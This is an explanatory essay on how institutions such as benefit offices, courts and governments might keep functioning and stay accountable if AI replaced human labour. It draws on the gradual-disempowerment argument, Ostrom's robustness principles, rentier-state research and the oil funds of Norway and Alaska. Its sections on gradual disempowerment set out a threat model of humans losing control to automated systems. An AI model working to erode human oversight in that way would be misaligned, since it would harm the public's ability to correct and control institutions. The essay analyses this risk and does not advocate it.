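# Keeping institutions working when human analysis and labour are no longer needed

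## What institutions depend on when people do the work

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles for dealing with some recurring matter, together with the organisation that carries them out. Courts, tax offices, regulators, armies, companies and parliaments are all institutions, and they have always depended on staff for analysis and labour. Staff can also refuse an order, leak a document, strike or resign, which constrains whoever runs the institution. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work instead, people might no longer provide either the work or the constraint. The question is which designs would then keep an institution doing its job and answering to the public. Human obsolescence is the condition in which an institution could produce its output without human analysis or labour. No institution has reached this condition, and it is used here as a premise.

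In an office that pays housing benefit, clerks read the claims, check payslips and tenancy agreements, and work out what each household should get. Suppose the legislature adds a rule that stops payment to anyone who misses two appointments, and the drafters forgot about people in hospital. The clerks find out within a week or two, when they telephone a claimant and reach a hospital ward. Testing legislation isn't their job, but they tell a supervisor, and if the supervisor does nothing they may delay the files, go to the union or call a newspaper. Software that applied the same rule would process claims faster and with fewer arithmetic errors, but it would stop paying hospital patients as soon as they missed a second appointment.

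The office's function is to get housing money to the households legally entitled to it. Its output is the number of claims it decides in a month. While clerks do the work, deciding more claims usually means getting money to more of those households, so people seldom distinguish the function from the output.

### Formal and informal checks

A formal check is a power written into law or a charter, such as a claimant's right of appeal, an auditor's right to inspect the books, or a legislature's vote. An informal check is a limit that exists only because the work needs people, who may refuse, delay, leak, strike or leave. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing an automated society, calls these limits "implicit guardrails". Its examples are employees who balk at an unethical task, whistleblowers who alert the public, and soldiers who refuse to fire on civilians. The book proposes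 strengthening the explicit checks before automation removes the implicit ones, partly by giving legislatures and courts their own AI for oversight.

Informal checks can do harm as well as good. A clerk who can stall an unjust cut can also stall the claim of a family he dislikes, and a strike may protect only the strikers' pay. Informal checks are also hard to separate from formal ones. An appeal helps a claimant because a registrar forwards the file, a judge reads it and a cashier pays what the judge orders. If one AI model refused the claim, summarised the file for the tribunal and audited the refusals at the end of the year, three formal checks would still exist, but a single mistake could pass through all of them. This is called a correlated failure, in which several checks fail at once for the same reason.

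Capture predates automation, but automation may change how it happens. A public body is captured when those it is supposed to govern steer it towards their own interests, as when a landlords' association ends up setting the housing office's policy on rents. Information capture, which can happen without bribery, comes from relying on an interested party for facts, analysis or drafts. An office that has dismissed its analysts must get its analysis elsewhere, and the supplier may have a stake in the answer.

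To compare cases as unlike as an army and a benefits office, one needs a common standard. An institution keeps working when four things are true of it:

1. Output continues: decisions, payments, rules or verdicts still come out.
2. The output still serves the people whom the institution exists to serve.
3. Somebody finds errors and puts them right.
4. Someone outside the operation can stop it or change it.

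The automated housing office produces enough output that a manager who watches only monthly volumes will think it is thriving. But it fails the hospital patients, and whether it corrects that failure depends on whether anyone has built a way to catch the problems that clerks used to notice in the course of their work. Outside control is a separate matter, because an office can diligently correct its own small errors and still be beyond the control of the legislature that set it up.

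### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that formal checks would weaken without informal ones. It covers whole economies, states and cultures, and its argument does not depend on any AI system plotting against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that these large systems produce, on the whole, outcomes that people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep the systems in line partly through explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems rely on human labour and thought. A government that starves or enrages its population loses workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so governments have a reason to hold back even where no law compels them. They note that this implicit influence is hard to recognise because it has never been absent. They concede that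 past regimes did abhorrent things, but those regimes still relied on people, so people kept some influence and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

Jan Kulveit argues in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight in the army, and that states without this need, which he compares to oil states, are less likely to be democratic. His co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is an aberration that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If that history is right, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits instead of workers' wages has lost one of the main reasons earlier governments had to represent people.

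This outcome can happen without anyone choosing it. CBS News illustrates the pressure with a hammer manufacturer whose owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. A competitor buys robots, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner either buys robots too or closes. Armies face the same pressure, since the side that waits for human decisions is slower. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist to be replaced by those who do not.

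Votes and rights can lose their force even if nobody repeals them. The most likely reason is that a vote binds a government only when officials carry out the result and when ignoring it would risk something like a general strike or a mutiny. If machines replace the officials and strikes are no longer a threat, the government has less to fear from ignoring a vote. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how neglect could have the same result. Institutions come to regard human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more of it, and people lose the skill through disuse until they can no longer contest what the machines decide. The paper treats each step as following almost automatically from the last, which is too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) allows that people could keep formal authority after losing effective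 influence, but treats their disempowerment as permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining that influence. Dependence alone need not lead to permanent disempowerment. Anyone designing an institution can use this condition to check whether people could still take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Suppose the housing office's budget rewards refusals. Some clerks will refuse fewer claims than this incentive encourages, out of decency or because they must face the claimant across a desk. Neither would restrain software tuned to the same target.

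The most troublesome part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that using one system to repair another shifts the burden. If AI takes most paid work and the government taxes AI profits to send everyone a monthly payment, household income recovers. But people who once earned a living from many employers now depend on the state for income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Their security depends on politics just as their influence over it has weakened. Laws protecting jobs face a related problem, because companies that gain from replacing workers have a reason to spend their growing wealth on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

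Critics have mostly accepted the mechanism but disputed the outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees that states would lose their incentive to put citizens first. It predicts that power would concentrate in a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict that humanity as a whole would lose control. It argues that income from machines would still go to the people who own them. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what their users intend, the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. The notes put the chance of everyone losing power, with alignment solved, at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

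That dispute about humanity's fate is important, but it matters less for a court or a benefits office. If either served only two hundred data-centre owners, it would fail the public about as badly as if it served nobody.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic raised a sharper challenge, using shareholders as the example. Most shareholders do no work for the companies they own and know little about what those companies do, yet the companies broadly serve their interests and people are happy to buy the shares. So a formal right can apparently hold without any labour behind it. This is a good counterexample to a crude version of the argument, in which people get only what their own work lets them extort, but it is weaker against the actual argument. A shareholder's vote has force because courts, auditors and company officers act on it, and those are people with careers,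 consciences and legal liabilities. Nobody knows what would happen to the shareholder's right if the auditors and the courts ran on the same software as the company.

### How deep institutions run

In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht approaches the same problem through leverage, by which he means people's power to defend arrangements that favour them. He describes three views of what would remain of existing institutions after full automation.

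On the "thin veneer" view, democracy, welfare and charity depend on ordinary people's bargaining power, which comes from their ability to strike, stop buying or revolt. If workers were no longer needed, these institutions would disappear too, leaving a subsistence payment at best. People would not keep their leverage as consumers either, since a small group of owners could do the consuming, and a state that hands out money to spend can stop handing it out. Giving every citizen a share of computing power would not solve the problem on this view, because a government could take the shares away from holders who have nothing else to bargain with.

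The opposite view is deep utopia, which Leicht finds in the essays of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI and argues for automating all jobs. On this view, people redistribute because they care about one another, they have redistributed more as they have grown richer, and AI will make goods so cheap that keeping everybody comfortable costs very little. Existing welfare systems would therefore deliver plenty. Leicht concedes that redistribution has grown with wealth. It even grew as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have reduced the threat of popular violence and, on the thin-veneer account, generosity too. He is less convinced about prices. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would be cheap to provide now, but nobody sells it, and today's standard of living may likewise become unavailable at a low price.

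Leicht himself holds the "thick veneer" view, in which habit, law and shared values would keep institutions working quite well for the first years. Afterwards they would decay, because redistribution depends on a common experience of work and risk that the owners of automated industry would no longer share with everyone else. Cuts would come slowly, and by then the people harmed by them would have no means of reversing them. He cites the United States' cuts to its foreign aid agency, USAID, a small expense with large reported benefits, as evidence that a low cost does not protect a programme. The example supports his argument more strongly than he spells out, because people who receive foreign aid cannot vote in the country that pays for it.

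The views differ most usefully in timing. If the veneer is thin, things should go wrong soon after people lose their economic role. If Leicht is right, the early years will look just as they would under deep utopia, so a newly automated agency that still treats people decently is weak evidence about what it will do after twenty years, when the staff who remember the old practice have retired. The disagreement about timing also affects policy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help. Leicht thinks slow decay gives few signals, and that they may arrive after people have lost their leverage. Whether waiting is safe depends largely on whether people will still have the power to act when they notice the problem.

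### Robustness, and why survival is not enough

Researchers have studied lasting institutions, mostly in places without computers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how villagers and fishers manage common-pool resources, such as forests, fishing grounds and irrigation canals, which many people use and any of them can exhaust. She first defined a robust institution, following Kenneth Shepsle, as one that lasts a long time and changes its working rules according to higher-level rules. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) later adopted an engineering definition, under which a robust system maintains some desired characteristics while its parts or its surroundings fluctuate. Applying this definition requires first saying which system is meant and which characteristics are desired.

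An office that has opened every morning for a century, under properly amended rules, is robust by the older definition, but whether it is robust by the newer one depends on what the office was for. Anderies and colleagues also point out that a robust system usually performs somewhat worse than a fragile one in ordinary conditions but loses less when a shock arrives. For example, in any month when a rule is sound, a clerk who spends an afternoon querying it gets less done.

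Ostrom's account of her method, in the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (2009), is disarmingly frank. She spent weeks looking for specific rules that successful systems had in common and found none, so she looked for regularities at a more general level and checked that the failed systems lacked them. That gave eight design principles:

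- The boundaries of the resource, and of the group entitled to use it, are clear.
- What each user receives is in proportion to what the user puts in, and fits local conditions.
- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to users.
- Penalties start small and rise with the offence.
- Disputes have a quick, cheap, local forum.
- Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
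- In large systems, smaller units of governance sit within larger ones.

Michael Cox, a graduate student who helped Ostrom with the research, coded 33 papers by other scholars assessing the principles. Twenty-four of the papers, or 73 percent, were moderately or highly supportive, and one was strongly negative. That is respectable support for a generalisation about institutions, but the evidence comes from forests, pastures, canals and fisheries, which are very different from a national tax authority.

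The principles about voice, monitoring and disputes carry over fairly easily to other institutions. The principle about proportion is harder to transfer because it assumes that users contribute something. In many irrigation systems they contribute labour, and Anderies and colleagues explain why that helps. When farmers turn out to clear a canal, everyone can see who is missing and what the work is for. If the people in charge asked them to build fine houses instead, the farmers could object that houses do nothing for the water. When users contribute money, they can't see who has failed to contribute or what the contributions are for. If human labour were no longer needed, users would have none to contribute, and designers would need another way to keep them informed and involved.

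Something similar happened in Taiwan, where seventeen irrigation associations ran the local canals and had a reputation for doing it well. Farmers had organised the associations and paid for them through fees. In the early 1990s politicians from both major parties, competing for rural votes, took up the farmers' hardship, and in 1993 the government agreed to pay their fees. The farmers kept their associations and their water, but they became much less willing to volunteer for work or monitor the canals. An association official complained that fewer and fewer of them understood their own systems. Maintenance declined steeply and the cost of water rose. Farming was already losing importance in Taiwan's economy, so the change in who paid the fees may not explain all of the decline. Anderies and colleagues attribute it to the broken link between farmers and associations, and the case shows that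 an organisation can survive a well-meant change but lose much of its function.

What workers know is of little use if nobody with authority acts on it. In the northern cod fishery, government scientists working from a model and highly aggregated data held that the catch was within sustainable limits. Fishers judged from their catches that the stock was in grave danger. They were right, and the fishery collapsed. The fishers could offer an informal correction, but the body that set the limits had no obligation to heed it. A design that merely kept people involved in the work would not have helped.

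### How near the premise is

Whether AI will ever make human work unnecessary is disputed, and as of late 2026 there is evidence on both sides. AI systems have advanced rapidly on tasks where somebody can verify success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also see a growing gap between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. This develops a position Narayanan and Kapoor took in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They attribute the opposing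 belief, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, to many AI chief executives. They argue that existing institutions are a source of stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Leicht also doubts that full automation is coming, but discusses it because leading developers say they are planning for it.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, human work would become obsolete unevenly, starting with work that somebody can check. Much of what courts and regulators do is hard to check. Nobody can look up whether a sentence was just or a safety margin adequate, so an agency that automated such work early to save money might not find out for years how well it was done. The problem of lost checks can therefore arise well before AI can do everything, as soon as an institution stops using people for some task, whether or not the replacement is as good.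 Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that when something then goes wrong there may be no human who can fix it.

### Evidence from partial cases

There is no fully automated institution to study, so the evidence has to come from places where part of the human contribution was missing, replaced or decisive. Nine such cases together cover money, force, judgment, expertise and consent.

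Four examples involve AI directly, and each partly fits the premise that human analysis and labour are no longer needed. Trial judges in Pakistan have used AI for part of their work. Researchers have run experiments in which AI decides a legal case outright. In the United States, AI has been used in drafting transport rules, a field related to aviation safety, where manufacturers already did much of the regulator's analysis. AI also now takes part in public deliberation, which raises the question of who or what should have a vote.

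The other cases are analogies. Norway and Alaska draw public revenue from oil, so their governments depend less on taxing work. Australia's Robodebt scheme used ordinary automation to make benefit decisions without the staff checks that had come before. American legislatures cut their own expert staff and had to find analysis elsewhere. By contrast, during South Korea's martial law of December 2024 and the crisis over OpenAI's board, the people were still there, and what they were willing to do affected the outcome. These two cases give some indication of what an automated army or company would lack.

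None of these nine cases tests the premise. An oil-funded government still employs human police and clerks, and a judge who reads an AI draft can reject it. The cases also don't show how often automation goes wrong, because spectacular failures attract inquiries and leave good records, while an office that quietly automates and copes leaves very few.

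## Oil-funded states, Norway and Alaska: governments that do not live on taxed work

Most governments are funded mainly by people's work. Income tax and payroll contributions come out of wages, and sales taxes come largely out of what wage earners spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to answer less to their citizens if AI profits replace this revenue. Oil is the nearest comparison because it can bring in enormous sums while employing very few people. Scholars have debated how oil money affects governments since about 1970.

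### The rentier state

In economics, rent is income that comes from owning something scarce, such as land or a mine, and not from working or taking risks. A rentier state lives mainly on rent from outside its domestic economy and so needs little tax from its citizens. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions for using the term:

- Rent dominates the economy (every economy has some).
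- The rent comes from abroad.
- Only a few people produce it, and everyone else distributes it or spends it.
- The government is the main recipient.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all of these conditions. Oil brought in more than 90 percent of their budget revenue, and no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labour force worked on producing and distributing the oil wealth. Beblawi considered it essential that the money came from abroad. Domestic rent requires a productive population at home, just as landlords need tenants who grow something. A country that sells oil to foreign buyers can live on the income while producing very little else.

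Beblawi argued that citizens who pay almost no tax are far less demanding about political participation. The budget becomes a list of spending promises, with no tax for anyone to object to. Governments gave out much of the oil money as favours. Kuwait's ruler bought land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. When the Kuwaiti government reserved shares in new companies for each citizen, people who didn't want theirs sold the right to them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Public services, though, were usually adequate and sometimes excellent, and cost users little or nothing. So these states produced output, and much of it reached the citizens it was for. Outside control was much weaker, because people received services as the ruler's gift and had paid too little tax to have grounds for demanding anything.

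Kulveit and colleagues base their comparison with oil states on this work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) build a theory on the same comparison, but expect AI to reduce a state's need for its people more than oil does. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries that need educated workers. An oil state also still has to hire soldiers and clerks. AI would not run out, and it could do the work of those soldiers and clerks.

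Some of their evidence is weaker than the theory. They list Norway among the states that get most of their earnings from resources, but also put oil at about 30 percent of Norwegian state revenue. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is extremely poor and has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but minerals still in the ground don't provide government revenue.

A comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog is evidence against any simple version of the resource curse. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez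 (2026), in *Position*, list Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures. Resource rents seem to free a ruler from needing the population's work without determining how the ruler uses that freedom. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers spent generously because they feared revolt.

### Oil and democracy across countries

Two countries are too few to show a general pattern, so researchers turned to large samples. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that exported more oil were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations. Oil money might let governments keep taxes low and hand out patronage, which reduces demands for democracy.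 It might pay for stronger security forces. Or growth from oil might not bring the social changes, such as wider education and more specialised work, that usually go with rising incomes.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because oil producers differ from other countries in many ways that predate the oil. A repressive government may also drive away other industries, making the country look more dependent on oil than it would otherwise have been. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid these problems by using statistical models to compare each country with itself between 1800 and 2006, which removes the influence of anything constant about a country, such as its geography. They found no resource curse. In a separate analysis of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that resource wealth had helped or made no difference in 45 and might have harmed eight.

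Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with Haber and Menaldo's data and models. They found no strong sign of a resource curse before the 1970s but a pronounced curse from about 1980, so each side was partly right.

Countries produced very little oil for most of those two centuries. None produced a barrel before 1860, none produced $100 worth per person until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the rent from oil outside the West. Governments then renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets, in a wave of nationalisations that peaked between 1973 and 1976. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate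 of oil producers, and at five times the rate if "oil producer" means at least $500 of oil per person instead of $100.

Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the trends in the 53 countries. Most of them had become somewhat more democratic over time, but this doesn't show that oil is harmless to democracy, because countries without oil had become more democratic by a wider margin.

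Andersen and Ross's result holds for any dividing year between 1982 and 1990, and the nationalisations give an independent reason to expect a change around that time, so they probably did not pick 1980 just to get the answer they wanted. Their account is the more convincing of the two. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) also concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

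Two points about this evidence matter for AI. First, oil had little effect on politics while it stayed in the ground, or even when a foreign company pumped and sold it. The trouble began when the state itself collected the rent. Second, nearly all of the evidence is about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, whereas the worry about AI is mostly that existing democracies will decay. The evidence on existing democracies is more encouraging. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not.

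### The size of the winning coalition

Rentier-state theory explains a government's behaviour by where its money comes from, whereas the rival selectorate model explains it by how many supporters the leader needs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out the model in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with some role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader must have to stay in power. In a democracy with majority rule, the winning coalition is just over half the voters. In a dictatorship that holds sham elections, the selectorate may be the whole adult population, but the winning coalition may be a few generals and party bosses.

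Leaders in this model want only to stay in office. They can spend revenue on private rewards for the coalition or on public goods that benefit everybody, such as clean water or a working court. Suppose a country has 100 people and revenue of 100. Its leader can either spend all 100 on a public good worth 3 to each person or divide the 100 among the coalition.

| Coalition size | Private payment to each member | Value of the public good to each member | What members prefer |
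|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.00 | 3 | Private payments |
| 33 | 3.03 | 3 | Private payments, barely |
| 34 | 2.94 | 3 | The public good |
| 51 | 1.96 | 3 | The public good |

The public good costs 100 and is worth 300 in total, but a selfish leader will buy it only with 51 supporters, not with five. This is true whether the 100 comes from income tax, oil money or a levy on data centres. Public spending then depends on whatever keeps the coalition large.

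The source of revenue can matter earlier, when a leader considers making the coalition smaller. In an extension of the example, a leader who governs with 51 supporters plans to shut out everyone except five loyal commanders. The public good gave each commander 3, so the commanders gain if revenue stays above 15 after the change. If revenue comes from the wages of the 95 people who are shut out, it may collapse, because they can strike, hide their earnings or emigrate. If it comes from wells or machines that the commanders hold, it stays at 100 and each commander gets 20.

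These numbers support the rentier argument less than one might expect. Even wage earners would have to cut revenue by more than 85 percent to make the plan fail, and few strikes have come near that. Taxpayers' economic leverage was probably never enough by itself. Courts, elections, and officials and soldiers who refused to go along must have provided much of the protection.

### Would taxed AI work like oil?

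Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and elections can govern even a radically automated future, and they reject the comparison with oil states. Voters don't want to starve, they say, so democracies will tax AI and redistribute the proceeds. They give three reasons why a government living on such taxes would still answer to its citizens. First, Beblawi's theory requires rent from abroad, and AI income would be domestic. Second, AI owners could withhold taxes or stop production, much as workers can strike. Third, if a few people or a single company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to tax, regulate or expropriate them.

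Goldstein and Salib read Beblawi correctly, and his wording favours them, since he wrote that even a substantial domestic rent is not sufficient. But his reason was that domestic rent needs a productive class of people alongside it, and human obsolescence would remove that class. Machines would keep the domestic economy productive whether or not most citizens contributed. Beblawi's reasoning therefore favours Kulveit and colleagues. A country that sold AI services to the rest of the world would also be collecting rent from abroad.

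Withholding gives the owners of machines real power, but less than a strike gives workers. If nurses strike, the government can fine or jail them, but it will still be short of nurses. If the owner of a data centre refuses to pay tax, the government can seize the data centre and keep it running, without the owner's staff if AI can do the technicians' work. The international oil companies lost their wells to governments even though they had tankers, expertise and control of most of the world's oil marketing.

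It also matters who can withhold revenue. In the example with 100 people, if the five commanders own all the machines, the other 95 have no way to reduce revenue. Goldstein and Salib expect ownership to spread, because a government that redistributes generously gives ordinary people the money to buy shares. That could happen, but the government would have to redistribute generously while most people still owned little. They concede that much depends on ownership, and that politics might look extremely different in some cases, such as if a government owned one dominant AI system. That government would be the main recipient of a rent that hardly anyone helps to produce, as in Beblawi's oil states.

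Goldstein and Salib's argument from expropriation uses the selectorate model. In that model, a democratic leader must satisfy a majority, and a majority gains from taxing a tiny minority that produces nearly everything, so heavy taxation is stable. This is a persuasive description of democracy, but it assumes too much as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that elections would still decide who governs once officials and soldiers were no longer needed. The selectorate model can't settle that question because it takes the size of the coalition as given. Goldstein and Salib offer some separate support. They argue that taking the vote away from people requires either broad consent or a coup, and that cheap new weapons might give leaders more to fear from citizens. Masi and Ricciuti's finding about established democracies is probably better support than either argument, although every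 democracy in their data still needed people to run it.

If voters expropriate the AI company, a further difficulty arises that Goldstein and Salib do not discuss. The state then owns the asset, and no private owners remain who could withhold anything. Citizens have used their votes to remove that protection, and have only elections left. Something similar happened with oil in the 1970s. Governments took the rent from a few private owners, often with popular support, and oil became an obstacle to democracy only afterwards. Most of those governments were already dictatorships, so the parallel does not show that an elected government would become one. It does suggest that taxing many private owners heavily is safer than having the state own a single system, even if both raise the same amount.

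### Norway's spending rule

In Goldstein and Salib's view, Norway's government remains responsive despite its large oil revenue because it depends on voters' consent and on private companies to extract the oil. Drago and Laine treat Norway as a near miracle of good governance. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on what the country had before it found oil: a stable democracy since independence in 1905, an effective civil service with little corruption, sound courts, and a press that scrutinised these institutions. When Drago and Laine wrote, Norway's oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant.

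Norway collects its oil income from a high tax on oil companies, its own stakes in the fields and dividends from Equinor, its majority-owned oil company. A law of 1990 set up the fund, which receives all of the state's net oil income and invests it abroad. Money may leave the fund only as a transfer to the national budget that the Norwegian parliament, the Storting, has approved. Under a guideline in place since 2001, governments should over time spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first put that return at 4 percent of the fund's value a year and, since 2017, at 3 percent.

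A fund that releases 3 percent of its value a year would have to be 33 times as large as the annual budget to cover all of it. Norway's fund is much smaller than that, so its ministers still have to tax wages and spending and defend those taxes at elections. The 3 percent guideline in effect restores the dependence on taxpayers that oil would otherwise have removed. An elected government imposed this limit on itself when spending the money would have been popular.

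The guideline is not in the constitution or any statute, and it allows extra spending in bad years. In 2020 the government spent more than 3 percent to pay for its pandemic response, and spending later fell back below that level. Most of the large parties have supported the guideline, and the finance ministry publishes the percentage with every budget, so the public would see if a government ignored it. Norway also has other taxes to fall back on, which makes the guideline easier to follow.

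Norway had its courts, civil service and press before it adopted the guideline, and one country's experience can't show how it would have worked without them. Even a government that follows the guideline every year can come to need taxpayers less, because three percent of a growing fund pays for a growing share of the budget.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar mineral income into a Permanent Fund, and allows the state to use the fund's principal only for investment. The legislature later passed an ordinary law with a formula for paying residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The state had abolished its personal income tax two years earlier, so most residents now received money from the state government and paid it none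 of their wages.

Oil prices fell sharply from 2014, and the state ran a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula required the state to pay. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. Alaska's constitution bars legislators from committing revenue to a purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The legislature must therefore approve the money every year, as it does for schools or roads, and the governor may veto it.

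Since then, the legislature and the governor have had to agree on the size of the dividend. A 2018 law limited how much the state could draw from the fund each year for dividends and public services combined, so a larger dividend now leaves less of that money for services. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that November after promising dividends at the full formula amount, but legislators repeatedly voted for less. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much.

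Alaska's protection for its fund's principal held. Removing it takes a two-thirds vote in each house and a majority of voters. Legislators stopped following the dividend formula as soon as it became expensive, because the dividend needed a new vote every year and keeping to the formula would have meant cutting services or bringing back an income tax. Legal force doesn't fully explain the difference, since Norway's guideline has less of it than Alaska's formula had and has lasted better. The guideline limits spending by a government that has other income, whereas the formula required a government with little other income to give money away. Norway's decision to keep taxing work probably protected its fund as much as any rule about the fund did.

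Every eligible Alaskan received the dividend, and the adult citizens among them could vote. In an advisory referendum in 1999, 83 percent of voters had opposed spending the fund's earnings on state government, but that majority could not secure the payment. Many of the same people also wanted schools and no income tax, and legislators could not satisfy all three demands, so the episode does not show that voters had lost control. It is still discouraging for anyone who would rely on a promised cash payment to replace wages. Alaskans lost about a thousand dollars each, and most of them had jobs. A household that lived entirely on such a payment would have far more at stake in each year's budget vote and no wages to fall back on.

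### Taxing and distributing AI income

Governments may run into trouble over AI income long before anybody's work is obsolete. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled what automation would do to budgets in the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education out of taxes. They start from an accounting identity for the deficit before interest payments, *b*, as a share of value added:

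*b* = *s*<sub>E</sub> − *τ*<sub>L</sub>*s*<sub>L</sub> − *τ*<sub>K</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>L</sub>) − *τ*<sub>c</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>E</sub>) − *τ*

Here *s*<sub>E</sub> is spending on public services and *s*<sub>L</sub> is labour's share of income. The tax rates on labour, capital and consumption are *τ*<sub>L</sub>, *τ*<sub>K</sub> and *τ*<sub>c</sub>, and the last term is all other taxes minus other spending. If labour's share falls and nothing else changes, the deficit grows by the fall multiplied by the gap between the labour and capital tax rates. For example, if the tax rate were 40 percent on labour and 20 percent on capital, a fall of 5 percentage points in labour's share would add 1 point to the deficit.

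In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but the deficit rises by nearly 1 percentage point of value added if public services expand as people grow richer and want more of them. If governments hold services fixed instead, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit. Growth from AI would therefore fund today's services, but meeting richer citizens' full demand for services would require higher tax rates.

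The model covers only modest automation and assumes that everyone stays employed, so it describes the approach to human obsolescence rather than obsolescence itself. But it shows how a government could gradually come to depend on AI income without choosing to. Bastani and colleagues find a growing gap in the budget as wages become a smaller part of the economy. Taxing capital more heavily is one obvious way to fill it.

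That assumes the state can reach the capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates a country like the United Kingdom that buys its AI from foreign companies. These companies charge British businesses more than the service costs to provide, and this margin, about 13 percent of national output, leaves the country as a licence fee. Businesses deduct the fee from their taxable profit, so corporation tax collects very little from it. The AI companies' owners then use the money to buy British assets.

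| Policy in the simulation | Tax raised from capital, % of output | Foreign share of the country's capital at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, shared among residents | 4.0 | 40% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because robots stay where they work, but most of the lasting profit in the simulation comes from AI models owned abroad. The size of that profit is an assumption, and Wossnig notes that leading AI developers were still losing money. The ownership figures are also towards the extreme end, because foreign owners in the basic simulation can only use their income to buy assets in the host country. The simulation's ranking of the taxes is more reliable than its figures.

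The simulation also limits Goldstein and Salib's argument about expropriation. When Wossnig gave the AI companies domestic owners, as in the United States, the profit stayed in the country and made wealth more unequal, but the government could tax it with an ordinary wealth tax. British voters cannot tax the wealth of an owner in San Francisco this way. They can tax what the company earns in Britain, at the risk of a trade dispute, but British elections give them no further control over the company.

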